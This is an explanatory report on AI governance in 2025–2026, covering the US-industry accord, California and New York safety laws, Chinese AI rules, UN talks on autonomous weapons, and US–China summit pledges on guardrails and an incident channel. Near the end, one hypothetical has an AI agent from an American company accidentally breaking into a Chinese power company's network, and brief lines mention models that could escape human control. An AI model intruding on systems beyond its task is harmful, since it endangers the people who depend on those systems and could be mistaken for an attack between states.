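On 29 September 2026, two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei wrote that the accord also encouraged steps like his embedded evaluators.

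Because all the main American competitors signed, none should fall far behind the others by paying for an audit. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. As Gan noted, it also doesn't limit the speed of development. Such a limit is the precaution most likely to make a country lose its lead. So the White House supported precautions that seemed compatible with staying ahead of China, but rejected a limit on speed because it did not.

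California and New York have passed binding AI safety laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal to block state AI laws, although the proposal's supporters had argued that conflicting state rules would help China.

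These laws show that rivalry with China does not rule out regulation in the United States, but they leave companies considerable freedom. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own thresholds and can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could lawfully have dropped its promise to pause under these terms by citing its competitors. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a federal law with mandatory testing and speed limits that would let states set stricter rules.

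### China's domestic rules

China regulates public AI services more tightly than the US government does. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of chatbots that could influence public opinion, and register them with the authorities, before offering them to the public. The internet regulator had registered 346 such services by March 2025. China has required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and rules on humanlike AI companions took effect in July 2026.

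A country that is behind in a race can therefore impose checks before release, but China's checks deal mostly with political content, illegal material and personal data. Official test standards require chatbots to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, many of them about politics. The standards do not test in similar depth whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon, so a company can satisfy Chinese regulators and still do badly in CAISI's tests.

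Competition may also have softened China's rules on generative AI. The April 2023 draft would have required AI output to be true and accurate. The final version, three months later, asked companies to take effective measures to make output more accurate, exempted systems not offered to the public, and added language about encouraging innovation. ChatGPT's success and the American chip controls of October 2022 had made catching up more urgent, but Chinese companies and legal scholars had also complained that nobody could comply with the draft. In 2025 China's legislature left a comprehensive AI law out of its annual plan. Some analysts think Beijing wanted to avoid slowing its companies, but the government did not give that reason, and it had often preferred narrow rules that it could revise quickly.

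## The record of international rules

Governments have been negotiating over AI since 2014, when talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva. By November 2026 they had produced several declarations, a human rights treaty, a UN scientific panel and a few understandings between the United States and China.

| Rule or body | What it requires | Whom it binds | Who checks | The three powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
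| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | People stay responsible for decisions to use them | Nobody legally | Nobody | All three accepted them |
| US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | Legal reviews, testing, training and a way to switch systems off | Nobody legally | Nobody | The US wrote it; China and Russia stayed out |
| Declarations of the military AI summits, 2023–2026 | Human responsibility and careful testing | Nobody legally | Nobody | The US signed twice, China once, Russia never |
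| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law | States that ratify it | National authorities, which report to other members | The US signed; China and Russia did not |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Nobody legally | Nobody | The US and China agreed; Russia took no part |
| UN scientific panel, 2025 | Nothing of states; experts report on the evidence | Nobody | No duties to check | China and Russia supported its membership; the US voted against |
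| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Talks about AI incidents | Nobody legally | Nobody | The US and China agreed; Russia took no part |

Only the Council of Europe convention creates legal duties, and it does not cover national defence.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

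In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, including that international humanitarian law fully applies and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons. The United States, China and Russia all agreed. This required little of them, because the principles neither define autonomous weapons nor prohibit any.

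A group of government experts then drafted possible elements of an agreement. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to start negotiating from that draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international campaign. A year later the experts reached consensus on the elements, but not on whether they should be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). During the talks that September, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft. They removed a requirement that a person check any AI-identified target before a strike, RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reported. That requirement would have barred drones like Russia's V2U from striking targets they had chosen on their own.

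The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. But Guterres had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, and the Red Cross regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate one. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the legal advocacy group Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road" in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

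Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia's delegation deliberately dragged out the talks, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. In early October, Washington had proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Washington gave some ground by accepting a shorter deadline and leaving open a binding result.

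Several American allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, also opposed a binding treaty. Yet in October, France and 49 other countries had called human control over the use of force urgent. A government can therefore support a rule in principle but resist a legal duty to follow it. Some delegates thought existing humanitarian law was enough.

Russia also obstructed for a reason unrelated to AI. It fought over procedure before the conference to stop the European Union from condemning the war in Ukraine there. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well members were following the CCW's existing rules.

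China says it will support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons when conditions are ripe. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, considers this ambiguity deliberate. China would also give up less under a treaty that used its own definition of the weapons. In a 2022 paper for the CCW talks, it listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: the weapon is lethal, operates without any human intervention throughout its task, cannot be switched off, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. A ban covering only weapons with all five features would still let China deploy a drone that hunts tanks by itself but obeys an order to return.

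### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty have also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but the votes show which countries want new rules. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, votes on these resolutions before the full Assembly.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
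|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

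Russia voted against all of these resolutions. China abstained in the first committee vote (described in CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*) and again in October 2026. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, then against in 2025 and 2026.

Competition with China cannot fully explain the change in the American vote, because that competition was already intense when the United States voted in favour. Trump, who opposes international regulation of AI, returned to office before the vote changed. The resolutions also became more demanding. In 2023 states mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect views for a report. In 2025 they urged the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiation", and in 2026 they called for negotiations.

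The Trump administration has also opposed milder proposals. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva about military AI, with the United States and Russia voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

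### Treaties with and without the great powers

States that want a ban could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued in Geneva that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months. The treaty banning cluster munitions took about that long to negotiate, from February 2007 to May 2008.

The United States, China and Russia never joined the cluster munitions ban or the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, and Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, decided to leave the mine ban because they feared a Russian attack. Military competition can therefore lead states to abandon a rule they have already accepted.

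The United States, China and Russia all accepted a 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled a portable laser weapon that year, and a Chinese company that had offered one at arms fairs later stopped making it. The ban was fairly easy to accept because blinding a soldier offers little advantage over shooting him, and armies could keep using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomous drones are harder to give up because they can attack despite jamming.

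### Declarations on military AI

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states say they will check whether military AI complies with the law, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train the people who operate it, test it rigorously, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States left that provision out of the November version.

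The declaration endorses careful testing, but it has no inspectors and no procedure for complaints. It did not stop the Pentagon from later halving the staff of its weapons-testing office and putting speed before caution.

The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain also hosted summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in February 2023. The organisers did not invite Russia. A similar number of countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not.

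At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. The United States and China both declined to sign. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

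His remark is good evidence that some officials think even non-binding restraints bring a military disadvantage. But delegates also said that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign, so competition with China and Russia was only part of the reason support fell.

### Rules for civilian AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires governments to ensure their use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can apply the same provisions to private companies or address the risks those companies create in some other way. The treaty takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council.

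Each country that joins the convention must have an oversight body and report to the other members, but foreign inspectors have no right to visit a laboratory. President Biden's administration signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, but Trump's opposition to international regulation makes American ratification unlikely. The Council expelled Russia in 2022 after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and China did not take part in the negotiations. Even if all three powers ratified the convention, they could still race, because it does not limit how capable AI can become and does not apply to weapons.

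The UN General Assembly created an International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, without a vote. The panel's 40 experts summarise research for governments, and the dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss policy. Both cover only non-military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation said the panel went far beyond the UN's proper role.

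A panel of this kind could still affect the race indirectly. In the formal models, a mutual pause depends on how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be, and governments that read the same evidence might agree more closely on that. The panel can do less about fear of a rival's armed forces, because it is not allowed to study military AI.

The United States has been more willing to endorse general statements on civilian AI. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with China and 26 other countries, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. It refused to sign the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, but a year later it joined China and more than 80 other countries in endorsing the statement of the New Delhi summit. That statement relied on voluntary measures and made no concrete commitments.

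### A promise about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Leaders of the two countries had never affirmed this together before, and the agreement followed months of reported resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). Both governments included the commitment in their official accounts of the meeting.

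The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still use AI to interpret radar signals, track an enemy's submarines or recommend targets. A president might then personally decide to launch missiles because of a false warning from software.

The statement did not change American policy, because the United States had already made the same commitment in 2022. It may have changed China's, since China had made no such public commitment, but outsiders cannot see how Chinese nuclear command works.

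In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command and communications systems, as well as over the decision to launch. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China did not. The United States, Britain and France had each already promised that humans would make the decision to launch, but the resolution covered more than that and could have restricted how nuclear powers use AI for communications and warning. The four countries' opposition also fits a general reluctance to let states without nuclear weapons set rules for those that have them.

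### Beijing and Washington, 2026

After visiting Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Trump said he had discussed AI guardrails with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol for best practices, including ways to keep powerful models from terrorists and other non-state groups, The AI Track's *Trump and Xi Discuss AI Guardrails as Nvidia Chip Exports Remain Unclear* reported. Officials had not decided how formal a channel for discussing AI should be. The Next Web called Trump's comments "less a substantive AI-policy announcement than a procedural signal".

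The summit in Washington that September had a clearer result. Both governments said in statements that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them.

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while China's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in wording matters little in practice, but it shows why one government's claim about what both agreed needs checking against the other's text.

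An incident channel could help if an AI agent from an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network. Beijing might take the intrusion for the start of an attack. Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened, provide technical records to back this up, and help shut the agent down. Neither side would have to reveal how its best models worked, and both would benefit from avoiding an unintended conflict.

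The channel will work only if both governments use it in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. A government that suspects a deliberate attack may also distrust a claim that the AI acted by itself, especially if real attackers could use the same excuse.

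Trump made clear that the channel was not a step towards slowing down, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said it led by at least a year, though most tests suggested a lead of four to nine months. He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Inspections would require that kind of openness, so his reasoning rules out most verified limits for as long as he thinks the United States is ahead.

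### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 Pacific Rim economies. The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect the same day. Trump told the other leaders that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. But he also said that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

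Press reports disagree about what Trump and Xi then settled in private. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. It says Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI's safety risks, and for AI always to remain under human control. It attributes these calls to Xi alone, though it records a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship.

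The American claim comes from Trump, who said at a White House press conference on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details of their content, timing or enforcement. He also said at the press conference, "Whoever wins SI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), reported the guardrails remark as an idea about what the countries could do together.

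The two leaders therefore probably agreed to work on guardrails but did not agree on any. This is more than Trump had offered in September. It is also consistent with his APEC speech, because a deal with China alone would not give other countries a say over American companies.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would extend the promise about nuclear weapons to all military uses of AI. But China's account does not mention military decisions, and the American delegation in Geneva said only that the leaders had discussed human control of autonomous weapons.

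Even if Bessent's account is accurate, "involved" could describe very different levels of human control. A soldier who approves each strike is involved, but so is a commander who launches a drone and lets it choose its targets for the next hour. Two months earlier, American delegates had helped remove the stricter requirement, a human check before each strike, from the Geneva draft. They declined to support a binding treaty in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The United States seems to want an understanding about human involvement that its armed forces are free to interpret.

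Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration on the same day that does not mention AI. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the limits of international courts, and nuclear risks, both in the full text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* and in the Russian version in Interfax's *Декларация глав России, Китая и США* (2026). The nuclear point, where the three leaders affirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, would have been a natural place for Russia to join the promise that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

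Trump and Xi may next meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) said that Putin had not yet accepted his invitation. The United States, as host, has narrowed the agenda to a few economic priorities and did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). A meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami is therefore more likely than the G20 itself to produce AI guardrails.

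Trump may also find it harder to deliver on an agreement. His party lost both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* cites analysts who thought this left him less room to keep promises to China. Beijing sees him as a check on Americans who want a harder line, so Chinese officials may hesitate to accept limits that a later president could abandon.

### Which rules the powers accept

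All three governments are most willing to accept a rule that requires little of them, either because they already follow it or because it commits them only to talk. They resist rules that would ban a weapon they expect to use or let outsiders judge their conduct.

The nuclear promise and the talks on autonomous weapons show how much incentives matter. No leader gains much by letting software decide whether to start a nuclear war, whatever a rival does, so the promise can hold without inspectors. Autonomous drones give an army an advantage whether or not its enemy has them, so a ban needs some way to detect and punish cheating, but the drafts in Geneva have concentrated on what to prohibit and restrict.

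The three powers also differ in where they will negotiate. Under Trump, the United States prefers direct talks with China and agreements with its allies. Four days before the Shenzhen summit, it signed a declaration with nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. Such agreements protect a lead without requiring restraint. China supports UN bodies and often speaks in favour of new rules, but it has abstained on resolutions about autonomous weapons and favours a narrow definition of such weapons. Russia has resisted most rules on military AI, but it supports a UN panel that is not allowed to study military uses.

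There is little evidence that any of these AI rules has changed a great power's behavior. Russia accepted the 2019 principles and later used drones that, according to Ukraine, could select their own targets. The United States reduced its testing staff after promising rigorous tests. China may have ruled out automated nuclear launches because of its statement with Biden, but it may never have planned them. The effect of the rules is uncertain partly because verification is weak, and a rule that nobody checks could change conduct without outsiders noticing.

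Supporters of declarations can reply that informal agreements often come before stronger ones. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before, and that fear probably did more than the hotline to make the treaty possible. The talks on autonomous weapons have moved much more slowly, taking seven years to get from the guiding principles to a mandate to write an instrument.

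None of the three governments has joined an international agreement that limits the capability or training compute of frontier models, or that requires a minimum amount of testing before release. The rules adopted so far therefore do almost nothing to reduce the commercial and military pressure to cut testing. Guardrails between the United States and China could be the first to address that pressure, but only if they cover how companies develop models as well as how militaries use them.
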